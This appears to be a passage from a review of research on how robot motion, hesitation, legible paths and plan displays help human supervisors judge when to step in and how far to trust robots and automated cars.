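Suppose the car in front brakes, and braking, holding speed and accelerating are worth 10, −50 and −80. The average is −40, so the gap between the best action and the average is 50. On an empty road, the same actions might be worth 9, 10 and 8, and the gap would be 1.

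Ordinary training can produce a policy with no randomness in its actions, which makes every state look critical by the entropy definition. Huang's team therefore gave their policies a bonus for acting randomly, so that they would act consistently only where the choice of action affected the reward. They still found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can earn the bonus through quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator treats every steering command beyond a limit as the same sharp turn, a policy can earn the bonus by varying its commands beyond that limit, without changing how the car moves.

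The supervisor compares the policy's critical states with their own idea of what matters. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car treats stopping as critical at red lights, for pedestrians on a crossing, and at empty crossings. One person might refuse to ride in it because it stops at empty crossings for no reason. Another might accept that, but notice that the list doesn't include pedestrians who cross elsewhere, and get ready to take over when one appears.

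People found such omissions hard to use in an earlier study, in which 72 participants rated their trust in policies that played Pong, a video game where a paddle has to return a ball. Participants either saw critical states that the researchers had chosen to be correct or faulty in one way, or heard only that the policy won 95% of the time. Trust fell reliably when the policy chose a wrong action in a critical state, but not when a critical state was missing, even though a missing state may be the only warning a supervisor gets.

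Participants also stepped in too often. Almost half of those who had seen the policy act correctly in critical states said they would take control when similar states came up. They may have had little reason not to, since they were answering yes-or-no questions and had no other robots to attend to.

The main study used two policies for steering a car along a simulated motorway. The better one had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps, while the worse one had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the policies could steer but not brake. The worse policy also failed in a few simple traffic scenes that the better one could handle.

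An observer could not have told these policies apart by counting crashes for a few minutes. If crashes occur independently, the observer would need to see roughly 1,000 crashes from each policy before the difference in crash rates exceeded two standard errors.

The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten groups of similar states, and picked the most critical state from each group. A third of the 60 participants saw these states, a third watched each policy drive for a minute, and a third saw how each policy acted in random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine test scenes, seven of which were critical.

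Only people who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but that difference was not statistically significant. As in the study of supervisors' safe sets, trust ratings and decisions to take control gave different results.

The p-value combines the answers for all seven critical scenes, so it shows that people were more cautious with the worse policy, but not that they stepped in where it was about to crash. Those who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. That could prevent unnecessary interventions with the better policy but lead to missed interventions with the worse one. Participants never took over a moving car, so the study can't show which effect would matter more.

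Huang and colleagues also leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that people shouldn't trust it, because it may fail in situations that did not come up in training. A supervisor who follows this advice will reject some policies that would have worked.

### Timing and pauses

People see doubt in a robot's timing even when its path stays the same. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) varied how fast an arm carried a cup to a handover, whether it sped up or slowed down, and whether it paused. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words. People often called the arm careful, cautious, deliberate or hesitant, as well as "slow" or "fast".

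In a second study, 40 people rated the motion at slow and fast speeds, each with and without a pause. A pause made the arm look less confident, competent and natural. Moving faster made it look more confident, but not reliably more competent. People also thought the cup was heavier when the arm moved slowly, so slowness can affect how they judge the load as well as the robot.

Another 40 people rated different patterns of speeding up and slowing down. More changes of speed generally made the robot seem less confident and competent. A single change from fast to slow got the best ratings, and participants often explained that the arm was slowing down to hand over the cup smoothly. People apparently don't mind a robot slowing down if they can see a reason for it.

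The researchers explain these reactions with a model in which the observer assumes that the robot is gathering information as it moves. The robot starts with an estimate of its surroundings that has precision τ₀, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. By the end of the motion, its precision is:

τ_f = τ₀ + Σ (T_{i+1} − T_i) × τ_obs / (1 + r‖v_i‖)

Here T_{i+1} − T_i is the time the robot spends on one step of the path and v_i is its speed during that step. τ_obs is the precision it gains per unit of time when standing still, and r controls how much movement blurs what it sees. The observer expects the robot to balance the total time, T_N, against the uncertainty that remains:

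cost = k × T_N + 1/τ_f

Suppose each second of delay carries a penalty of 0.6, and a one-second pause adds 0.5 to the robot's precision. If the robot starts with a low precision of 0.5, pausing reduces the variance by 1, from 2 to 1, which is more than the penalty. If it starts with a precision of 1, pausing reduces the variance by only 0.33, from 1 to 0.67, which is less than the penalty. Pausing is worthwhile only when the robot is unsure, so an observer who sees a pause concludes that the robot is probably unsure.

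The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average confidence ratings. However, Zhou and colleagues had only eight timings to compare and chose three of the model's settings to fit the same ratings. When they fitted the model to random ratings, the average correlation was 0.3, so the result isn't just an effect of the fitting. They didn't test the model on new timings or new tasks.

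### What hesitation can mean

Zhou's team had trouble sorting the words people used to describe motion, because people called slow or interrupted movement both "deliberate" and "hesitant." "Deliberate" suggests a capable robot taking care, while "hesitant" suggests one that may not manage the task. A supervisor would want to leave the deliberate robot alone and might need to help the hesitant one.

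Hesitation can also reflect yielding, replanning or failure, and the setting affects how people interpret it. Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dance2Hesitate* that a pause that signals deference in one setting may look like an obstruction in another. They recorded dancers expressing slight, significant and extreme hesitancy, partly by guiding a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks. The recordings could help engineers make robots hesitate to different degrees, but the researchers haven't yet asked observers how they interpret the movements.

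Some robots are designed to hesitate out of politeness. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Moon and colleagues, who copied the way two people hesitate when they reach for the same object. They gave these movements to a robot arm so that it and a person could settle who goes first. A supervisor whose camera shows the arm but not the person's hand could easily mistake the hesitation for a fault.

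Bector's team tried to give different kinds of uncertainty different movements. They split the hand's velocity v into a part that brings it closer to the object and a part that carries it around the object. If ĝ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the hand to the object, the speed of approach is:

ρ = v · ĝ

A positive ρ means the hand is approaching, zero means it is keeping its distance, and a negative value means it is backing away. The confident arm approached directly with one pause. The curious arm kept approaching but swung from side to side, as if to see the object from several angles. The hesitant arm paused five times and backed away slowly three times. The fearful arm backed away once, abruptly, and shivered.

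The researchers showed 55 people animations of all four motions. For each motion, people chose the intended label most often: 47 chose it for the confident arm, 38 for the fearful one, 34 for the hesitant one and 29 for the curious one. But 13 people thought the curious arm was hesitant, and 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful. When people described the hesitant arm in their own words, they most often wrote "confused".

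Supervisors would probably do worse than the participants did. Participants saw the four motions together and chose from a list that included all four intended labels, so they could work out some answers by elimination. A supervisor usually sees one robot at a time and has no list.

A supervisor who mistakes curiosity for hesitation could intervene unnecessarily, because a robot looking for a better view may soon solve the problem itself. In paired comparisons by Bector's team, longer pauses made the hesitant arm look more hesitant and the fearful arm more fearful, but did not reliably affect how curious the curious arm looked. Wider sideways swings made it look more curious. Backing away was the clearest sign of hesitation: 54 of the 55 participants judged an arm more hesitant when it retreated five times than when it retreated once. A designer might therefore use sideways movement to show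 that a robot is gathering information and retreats to show that it may need help, and avoid relying on pauses for either.

People may see a robot clearly retreat and still not realize that it is likely to fail. In *Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories in Robotic Manipulators*, Bangalore Raghu, Lohrmann and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch an arm perform six styles of movement. Two were hesitant, with repeated retreats meant to show that the robot was unsure of succeeding. People rated the hesitant arm as less competent than a happy, sad or shy one, but about as competent as an angry one, which moved quickly and directly. A low competence rating can therefore reflect a general dislike of the movement. The researchers also didn't ask people to predict whether the arm would complete a task.

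### Revealing a wrong guess about what the user wants

A robot may also be able to do a task but pursue the wrong one. This can happen in shared autonomy, where a person steers an arm with a joystick while software infers which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. People with motor impairments can use such arms to pick things up or feed themselves. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from an efficient path which one the software has chosen.

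Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapted legible motion to this problem. At each moment, the software scores every movement a that the arm could make next:

L(a) = ln P(a | chosen object) − ln P(a | most similar alternative)

Each P is the probability that a user would make this movement if they wanted that object, so L is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The software picks the movement with the highest value of λ × L + Q, where Q increases as the arm gets closer to the chosen object. If λ is 0, legibility has no effect and the arm takes the most direct route.

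The software also takes more control as its confidence rises and the arm gets closer to the object. The user's share of the movement starts at 60%. Near the object, that share falls to 40% when the software's confidence is 80% and to 20% when its confidence is 100%. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm finishes on its own.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot, with help from software, towards one of two targets that were close together. Halfway through, the program paused and they had to say which target the software had chosen. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, hardly better than guessing. They were correct in 96% with moderately legible assistance (λ = 5) and 99% with strongly legible assistance (λ = 10). They thought the software had understood them in 38%, 96% and 99% of trials, respectively.

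Participants rated collaboration about equally good at the moderate and stronger legibility settings, and some found the stronger setting too assertive. Moderate legibility therefore gave most of the benefit.

Fifteen other people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27%, apparently because they could see when the software had identified the box they wanted and leave more of the work to it. The legible route was less direct, which increased the average time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

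Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the software is confident but wrong. They warn that the assistance could then make the mistake more obvious but also harder to resist. A user who notices the error when the robot is near the wrong object might control only 20% of the movement. Pushing the joystick the other way should lower the software's confidence and return some control to the user, but the experiments don't show whether this would happen quickly enough.

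### What each method needs

The robot can act out an attempt only if it detects that it is stuck. This is fairly easy when a door won't open, because the hand stops moving, but much harder when a grip is slowly slipping or the vision software has mistaken one object for another. Automatic failure detectors might catch some of these problems, but when they miss one, the robot will carry on and its motion will look normal.

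Critical states can reveal mistakes that the robot does not detect, because the supervisor checks them. If a policy treats stopping at an empty crossing as critical, for example, most drivers would notice the error. However, the supervisor must know the task well and guess from ten examples how the policy will act elsewhere. An experienced warehouse worker might manage this for a packing robot, but a remote operator in their first week may not know which situations are missing from the examples.

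Hesitation is useful only if the robot's confidence estimates are accurate. Bector's team mention work by van den Brule and colleagues in which warning signals before poor performance gave people more appropriate expectations of a robot. Those signals came before real lapses, but a robot that misjudges its chances of success can't reliably warn people in this way.

Suppose a robot fails at 10 out of 100 tasks. If it hesitates before 8 of the failures and 9 of the 90 successes, it fails in 47% of the tasks where it hesitates and about 2% of the others. A supervisor could then safely give most of their attention to the tasks where it hesitates. If its confidence estimates are poor, it might instead hesitate before 4 of the failures and 27 of the successes. It would then fail in 13% of the tasks where it hesitates and 9% of the others, so hesitation would do little to help the supervisor choose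 which tasks to watch.

A robot's pauses and retreats could look the same, and convey the same doubt, whether or not it was really unsure. Zhou's and Bector's teams set the timing and the retreats themselves rather than linking them to a robot's real confidence. Their experiments show that people can often recognise doubt in a robot's motion, but not that a doubtful-looking robot is more likely to fail. An overconfident robot using the same movements would approach quickly and directly, and so look capable, even on tasks where its supervisor needed a warning.

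## Does legible motion help supervisors step in at the right moments?

A supervisor who guesses a robot's goal early still has to decide whether the robot will succeed and how long to wait before stepping in. Most experiments on legible motion measure only the guess. Wang and colleagues also measured decisions about stepping in, using a robot arm that had to put coloured shapes into matching holes. They varied how legibly the arm moved and how often it succeeded, and counted both missed and unnecessary interventions.

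### Sixty people and one arm

Each of the 60 participants supervised the arm for 64 placements, 16 with each of four shapes. Participants corrected the arm by taking hold of it and pushing, and the motors yielded to the push. When they let go, the arm continued to the nearest hole.

The researchers divided the participants into six groups of ten. Three groups had a good robot, which planned to succeed in 75% of placements, and three had a poor one, which planned to succeed in 25%. For each robot, one group saw predictable motion, one legible motion and one illegible motion, in which the arm first headed towards holes it did not plan to use.

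The arm followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The promised bonus gave them a reason to prevent failures, while an unneeded correction took only a little effort.

Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to lead to earlier corrections and more accurate decisions. They also expected people to trust the good robot and doubt the poor one, and so to miss more of the good robot's failures and interrupt more of the poor robot's successes.

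Legibility had no significant effect on either kind of error. The robot's record affected both, but in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. The table gives the published rates and the equivalent averages per person over the 64 placements.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 48 | 16 |
| Missed interventions | 11.3% of failures, or 5.4 | 2.8% of failures, or 0.4 |
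| Planned successes | 16 | 48 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 2.0% of successes, or 0.3 | 9.8% of successes, or 4.7 |

By these figures, people made between five and six mistaken decisions with each robot. Nearly all were missed interventions with the poor robot and unnecessary interventions with the good one.

### A discrepancy in the figures

The number of corrections in the same paper doesn't match the published rates. The 30 people with the poor robot made 1,411 corrections, or 47 each. At the published rates, they would have missed 11.3% of the failures and interrupted 2.0% of the successes, which works out to about 43 corrections each.

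The numbers fit much better if the paper swapped the two missed rates by mistake. If people missed 2.8% of the poor robot's failures, they would have made 47.0 corrections each, which matches the count. For the good robot, the paper counts 18.0 corrections per person. The published rates imply 20.3, and swapping the missed rates gives 18.9. The paper also reports the share of uncorrected placements that were failures, and those figures don't follow from the published rates either.

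A labelling mistake therefore seems likely, though only the original data could confirm it. If the missed rates are swapped, people missed 1.4 failures with the poor robot and 1.8 with the good one. Adding the unnecessary interventions gives a total of 1.7 mistaken decisions with the poor robot and 6.5 with the good one. People would then have missed a larger share of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had expected. The result for unnecessary interventions already fits the number of corrections, and the finding that legibility had no effect doesn't depend on how the two robots are labelled.

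### Why legibility may have made no difference

The experiment could have detected only a very large effect of legibility. Twenty people saw each kind of motion, and participants missed an average of only 7.0% of failures. Judging by how much individuals varied, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two kinds of motion only if their missed rates differed by at least about 7 percentage points, so legible motion would have had to prevent almost every missed intervention. For unnecessary interventions, the difference needed to be about 11 points, although the average rate was only 5.9%. Wang and colleagues mention the small groups as a possible reason for the result.

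People also made little use of the early part of the movement, when legible motion helps most. With legible or predictable motion, they let the poor robot complete about 95% of its path before they stepped in, and the good one about 85%. By then the arm was so close to a hole that anyone could see where it was heading. Waiting was safe in this task because a late push worked as well as an early one. Someone stopping a heavy arm or a moving car would need to decide sooner, and might benefit more from an early sign.

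Legibility could also have helped people catch the failures in which the arm aimed for a hole of the wrong colour, which were half of the total, but not the near misses beside the correct hole. The published rates combine both kinds, so the average could hide a benefit for wrong-colour failures.

The worst result of any failure was a misplaced shape, which couldn't hurt anyone, so the experiment can't show whether motion helps people judge if a robot has detected a hazard. In the safe-set experiment, the motion did show whether the robot had detected an obstacle, and supervisors made fewer unnecessary interventions when robots turned earlier.

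### High expectations and the benefit of the doubt

Wang and colleagues suggest that people come to expect a lot from a good robot and step in at any sign that it may fall short, but with a poor robot they wait until it is clearly about to fail.

The timing of the corrections supports this. With legible motion, people corrected the good robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the poor one after 14.8, with a similar gap for predictable motion. However, the analysis treated 1,950 corrections as independent although each person made many of them, and the researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the statistical evidence. The benefit of the doubt should also lead people to miss more of the poor robot's failures, but a labelling mistake may have reversed the result for missed failures.

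A supervisor who relied on the robot's record would be quicker to interrupt the poor robot. Before the arm moves, the odds of failure are 3 to 1 for the poor robot and 1 to 3 for the good one. If both then make the same ambiguous movement, the odds of failure remain nine times higher for the poor robot. In the experiment, however, people interrupted a larger share of the good robot's successes than of the poor robot's.

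If the missed rates are reversed, practice could explain the results without any change in expectations. People supervising the poor robot saw three times as many failures, and may have become better at recognising them. People did miss fewer failures in the second half of the session. But the difference in unnecessary interventions persisted after the first 32 placements, when people interrupted 9.1% of the good robot's successes and 2.1% of the poor one's.

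The rate of unnecessary interventions for the good robot also varied widely between people. Its standard deviation was 17 percentage points, almost twice the average, so a few people who intervened often probably account for much of that rate.

### When the robot learns from its supervisor

Missed and unnecessary interventions both distort what a robot learns from its supervisor, because many methods for learning from corrections assume that people can tell when the robot is about to make a mistake and step in only then.

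By the published rates, the poor robot completed about 21 placements without correction, and 5.4 of them were failures. An algorithm that treated silence as approval would learn from bad examples about a quarter of the time. If the missed rates are reversed, the share falls to about 8%. Nearly a quarter of the corrections people made to the good robot were unnecessary. An algorithm that assumes people correct only mistakes would treat the original path as faulty in those cases.

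The start of a corrected path can also mislead a robot that learns from corrections. People let the poorly performing robot travel almost all the way to the wrong place, so the fact that they didn't push it earlier doesn't mean they approved. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the start of the path less weight, especially when the robot performs poorly, and relying more on the correction itself.

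They also suggest that designers consider letting a good robot occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes, so that people make fewer unnecessary corrections. This seems a poor idea for a robot whose supervisor is responsible for safety, because the supervisor needs an accurate record to judge the robot by, and deliberate mistakes would make it misleading.

In a follow-up study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked which features of the arm's motion predict when people will step in. They used recordings of 120 people and 3,585 corrections from the same task. They gave a neural network seven measures of the arm's motion over time, including legibility, distance from the goal and how much each movement lengthened the total route. They then removed one measure at a time to see whether the predictions got worse.

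No single measure was essential. The network's predictions got worse for most of the periods the researchers tested when they removed route efficiency, and for some periods when they removed how directly the arm was heading for the correct hole. They do not name legibility among the measures that mattered, but people may still have used it. A path that clearly points to one hole also tends to be direct, so the network could get much of the same information from the other measures. Predictions improved without distance from the goal, which suggests that people paid more attention to how the arm was moving than to how far it had left to go.

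The robot's software also estimated which hole the supervisor intended better when it used the timing of the correction along with the position and direction of the person's first push, rather than the push alone. This benefit disappeared when the researchers included the corrections that came latest in the motion, because people who wait until the end usually take hold of the arm close to the correct hole.

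### Robots in tunnels

Supervisors of mobile robots often have to judge whether a robot that has stopped will recover without help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. They could see its camera feed, a map and its planned path, and could redirect it once in each tunnel. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour up to the point where they stepped in. The researchers then continued the simulation to compare how much ground the robot covered with and without the intervention.

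The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the more experienced participants, who gave the robot longer to recover. Novices usually intervened because the robot had stalled, come close to an obstacle or returned to somewhere it had already been. The robot did not cover a reliably larger area after a novice intervened than it did alone, but it did after interventions by the other two groups. Novices were still about as confident as experts, with ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, though there were only five experts and some participants did not give a rating.

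In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it entered a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Such a mistake is harder to spot than a stall, because a robot that keeps moving in the wrong direction looks normal unless the supervisor is also following the map.

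*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a study of a robot asking for help, using a four-legged Spot robot made by Boston Dynamics. Participants decided whether each of the robot's alerts called for an intervention while they monitored its exploration on a map and checked the objects it had detected. Supervisors with this many tasks could easily miss a brief movement, however legible it was. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. The experiment didn't vary how the robot moved, so it can't show whether clearer motion would have helped the novice participants.

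A robot can ask for help only with problems it detects. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* reports that people's button presses were effective against failures the robot could not detect. The researchers expect users would catch fewer of these failures if they watched only some of the time.

### Taking over a car

Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem when the system fails without warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) calls this a silent failure. The driver has to notice from the road and the car's behaviour that something is wrong, and then has little time to act.

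In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for a driver and an automated car to share the steering. Under shared control, both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. Under traded control, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Twenty-four people in a driving simulator overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly not detected.

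Under shared control, drivers reacted faster and kept a larger margin before a collision with the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it, since they used a different indicator of the driver's response in each mode. The larger safety margin is better evidence that continuous steering helped. A driver who is already steering may feel the wheel begin to turn the wrong way, and doesn't have to switch from watching to steering.

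Every automated drive contained a failure, and the researchers had warned people that the system might cause collisions. Staying ready to intervene at all times was therefore the right strategy, and the results provide little evidence about how often drivers would interrupt a car that was working properly.

In *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, Britten and Hankey (2023) had 36 people ride around a test track in the driver's seat of a car that appeared to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it from the back. Near the end, the car braked hard or swerved to avoid a box in its lane. Most participants glanced at the box but neither intervened nor prepared to. This suggests that a sudden movement doesn't always provoke an unnecessary intervention, at least if the driver can see the reason for it. But the study simulated a level of automation at which drivers don't have to monitor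 the road, so participants may have been less inclined to intervene than a supervisor would be.

It is also hard to record exactly when drivers step in. Wang and Zhou collected takeovers on real roads, and in 65.6% of those where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the assistance switched off. Researchers who treat the switch-off as the moment of intervention will therefore often place it too late, and may mistake the driver's own braking for the movement that prompted the takeover.

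### Showing the plan on a screen

If drivers failed to intervene mainly because they didn't know what the car would do, showing them its planned path should help. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator, each of whom faced six silent failures. One group saw no extra information. The others saw coloured boxes round the objects the car had detected, a green line along its planned path, or both, projected onto the view ahead. During a failure, the box round a hazard could be missing, or the green line could run straight through the hazard.

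Drivers failed to take over in 14.5% of the failures. The displays had no significant direct effect on takeovers, although drivers trusted the system more when they could see its planned path. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation, and drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. This makes sense because a missing box shows directly that the car has not detected something, whereas a driver has to compare the green line with the road to spot the same problem. With only 12 drivers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on takeovers.

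A display can also reduce interventions without making supervision better. *In-Vehicle Human-Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (2026) tested a display for drivers in a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow each other closely. Drivers intervened 80% more often without the display. With it, the collision rate was higher in all three braking scenarios (38.8% vs. 20.0%, 44.7% vs. 27.1%, and 32.7% vs. 18.0%), but the differences were not statistically significant, so the display may not have caused them. Counting only interventions would have shown a clear improvement and missed the possible increase in collisions.

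## Does legible motion lead people to trust robots that deserve it?

Legible motion that makes people trust a robot more improves their supervision only if the robot deserves the extra trust. To test this, researchers have to vary both the robot's quality and its motion, then check whether people trust better robots more. Most studies of legible motion and trust used a single robot that always did its job, so they can show whether legible motion raises trust but not whether the increase is deserved.

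Suppose people use a 1-to-7 scale to rate their trust in two delivery robots. One robot crosses roads safely, and the other often fails to notice cars. The table gives invented ratings for ordinary motion and for two legible designs.

| Motion | Trust in the safe robot | Trust in the unsafe robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Legible design A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Legible design B | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

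Design A raises average trust by 1 point, but people also trust the unsafe robot more and are no better at telling it apart from the safe one. Design B lowers average trust slightly but more than doubles the gap between trust in the safe robot and trust in the unsafe one. A researcher who tested only the safe robot would see trust rise by 1 point with A and half a point with B, and would recommend A.

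Ratings also don't show what people would do. A supervisor who steps in only when their trust falls below 3 would let both robots cross the road under every design in the table. A good test must therefore include decisions about whether to rely on the robot.

### Working beside an arm

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each participant worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, the last of which avoided collisions but took an erratic route to the cup. All reaches took the same amount of time.

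When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They didn't finish the whole order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess.

Participants rated their trust using statements such as "The robot was trustworthy". They did not trust the robot significantly more when its motion was legible than when it was predictable, and they felt about equally safe with both. They trusted the robot significantly less when its motion was functional.

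With all three kinds of motion, the robot was programmed to fetch the same cups and avoid collisions, so its skill did not vary. The lower trust in functional motion therefore came from how the robot moved. People mainly complained that this motion made the robot hard to coordinate with, which is a fair reason to prefer working with a different robot. But a supervisor would have been wrong to take the erratic path as a sign that the robot would fetch the wrong cup.

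When people found a motion easy to work with, they also credited it with qualities it didn't have. Some called the legible path direct or efficient, although it was less efficient than the predictable one. People's ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91. Dragan and colleagues think people decided afterward that the motion they could follow was the motion they would have expected.

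### Picture stories and human partners

Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, found that legibility raised trust. They showed each of 322 people one of eight versions of a picture story about a robot on its way to a charging station, and had them fill in questionnaires. The versions covered every combination of high or low explainability (whether people can tell why the robot acts), legibility (what it is doing) and predictability (what it will do next).

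The trust questionnaire measured performance trust, which concerns ability and reliability, separately from moral trust, which concerns qualities such as sincerity. Explainability and legibility raised both kinds, while predictability raised only performance trust. None of the three affected people's anxiety about the robot.

However, people didn't distinguish between these qualities. The researchers also developed a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems, and one part measured illegibility with statements such as "I am unsure what the robot does." Changing the story's legibility accounted for only 3% of the variation in those answers that the other factors left unexplained, while changing its explainability accounted for 13%. A robot that explains itself may therefore get a high legibility score even if people can't read its movements.

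The robot's skill did not vary between the stories, and participants saw pictures rather than motion. The results show that a robot can gain trust by seeming easier to understand, even when people learn nothing new about how well it works. Angelopoulos and colleagues themselves warn that transparency can lead to overtrust.

People seem to connect legibility with trust when they work with each other, too. In *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 44 people worked in pairs, without a robot, to organise a cluttered table, first with 20 objects and then with 40. Participants who found their partner's movements more legible tended to trust that partner more (a correlation of 0.58) and to feel safer (0.47).

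The researchers did not vary how skilled or careful the partners were, so the correlations have several possible explanations. Clumsy partners may have been both harder to read and more likely to bump into someone, in which case people had good reason to trust them less. Or people who liked their partner may have rated everything highly.

The interviews are more useful to a robot designer. People mentioned timing most often, and 72% described behavior such as waiting or hovering over an object before picking it up. Several said they could not tell exactly which object their partner wanted but could quickly identify the group it belonged to. Identifying the group was enough to avoid a collision, but it would not raise most legibility scores.

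### Body language, text and speech

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared expressive motion with more explicit signals on the four-legged Spot robot. They made 78 short videos of the robot at a crossing, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Across the videos of each scene, the robot followed the same route but gave different signals. Some signals were movements, such as leaning towards a turn or crouching to give way, and others were lights, text on a display or spoken phrases. In some videos it gave no signal.

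The researchers recruited 210 people online. Each watched ten videos, predicted what the robot would do next, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Expressive body motion | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

People had six answers to choose from, so 14% is about what they would have scored by guessing. They scored three times as high with body motion, although the researchers had not optimised the movements for legibility. Text and speech had an advantage because the phrases nearly matched the answers. Someone who read "TURNING LEFT" only had to choose "Turn Left". The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, which would make it easier to read than on a real robot some distance away.

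Average confidence fell from about 4.7 with no signal to 4.2 with body motion, even though people made far more correct predictions. This may be an improvement, because people without a signal were fairly confident but usually wrong. Their confidence matched their accuracy better once they saw the robot lean or crouch.

Trust averaged about 4.5 with no signal and just over 5 with text or speech, but the differences between signals were not statistically significant. The robot took the same route whatever signal it gave, so it was equally safe in every version of a scene, and equal trust was the right response. But people would also have given equal ratings if they had ignored safety. The researchers would have needed some videos of an unsafe robot to tell whether people were taking safety into account.

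The closest test was a set of videos in which robots gave conflicting signals, such as one that displayed a right turn while twisting its body to the left. A supervisor would have good reason to suspect a fault in such a robot, yet the conflicting signals reduced trust only slightly.

Workers who share a floor with robots also ask for explicit signals. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, brought together five small studies of robots that carry goods at Amazon warehouses. In one, workers acted out how a robot should behave when it met a person head-on in an aisle. Those who played the robot signalled which way they would go, as a car does with its indicators, instead of using legible motion. Most groups also wanted the robot to stop briefly to show that it had detected a person.

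In another of the studies, 16 workers walked near a robot and described what they noticed. One saw it stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. Fraune and Knepper point out that the worker did not know whether the robot could detect people. They add that robots sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects, so a sudden stop could even result from a sensing error. The researchers did not compare good robots with bad ones, so they can't say how often such guesses were right.

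### Passing in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway already knows it is heading for the other end and needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested what a robot should signal in this situation. They had 45 people walk back and forth along a 2-metre-wide hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way at up to 0.33 metres per second.

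Each person met the robot under five controllers. The first made the robot's destination clear, which in a hallway meant driving roughly straight ahead. The second signalled a passing side chosen at random. The third signalled the side the person seemed less likely to take, and changed its choice if necessary. The fourth, Social Momentum, treated the person and the robot as two bodies starting to circle each other, and favoured movements that strengthened that rotation. The fifth avoided collisions without trying to signal anything.

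To measure how early each encounter was settled, the researchers calculated at every moment how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity:

closest distance = ‖Δp + τΔv‖, where τ = −(Δp · Δv) / ‖Δv‖²

Δp and Δv are the robot's position and velocity relative to the person, and τ is the time until they are closest, or zero if they are already moving apart. The encounter counts as settled once the predicted distance between their centres reaches 0.8 metres and stays above it until they pass.

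Suppose the robot is 4 metres ahead of a person and 0.3 metres to one side, and the gap along the hallway is closing at 1.4 metres per second. If neither moves sideways, their centres will pass only 0.3 metres apart and they will probably collide. If the robot drifts away from the person's path at 0.2 metres per second, their centres will be 0.86 metres apart at the closest point, after about 2.8 seconds. A small sideways movement is therefore enough to avoid the collision if it starts early.

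| What the robot signalled | Settled before passing | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side, by Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Side, adapted to the person | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Side, chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

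Signalling a side worked better than signalling the destination. With all three side-signalling controllers, people changed speed less abruptly than with the destination controller or the one that signalled nothing. They also rated the two adaptive controllers as more competent than the other three. Some said the robot signalling its destination took the same path as they did and seemed about to bump into them.

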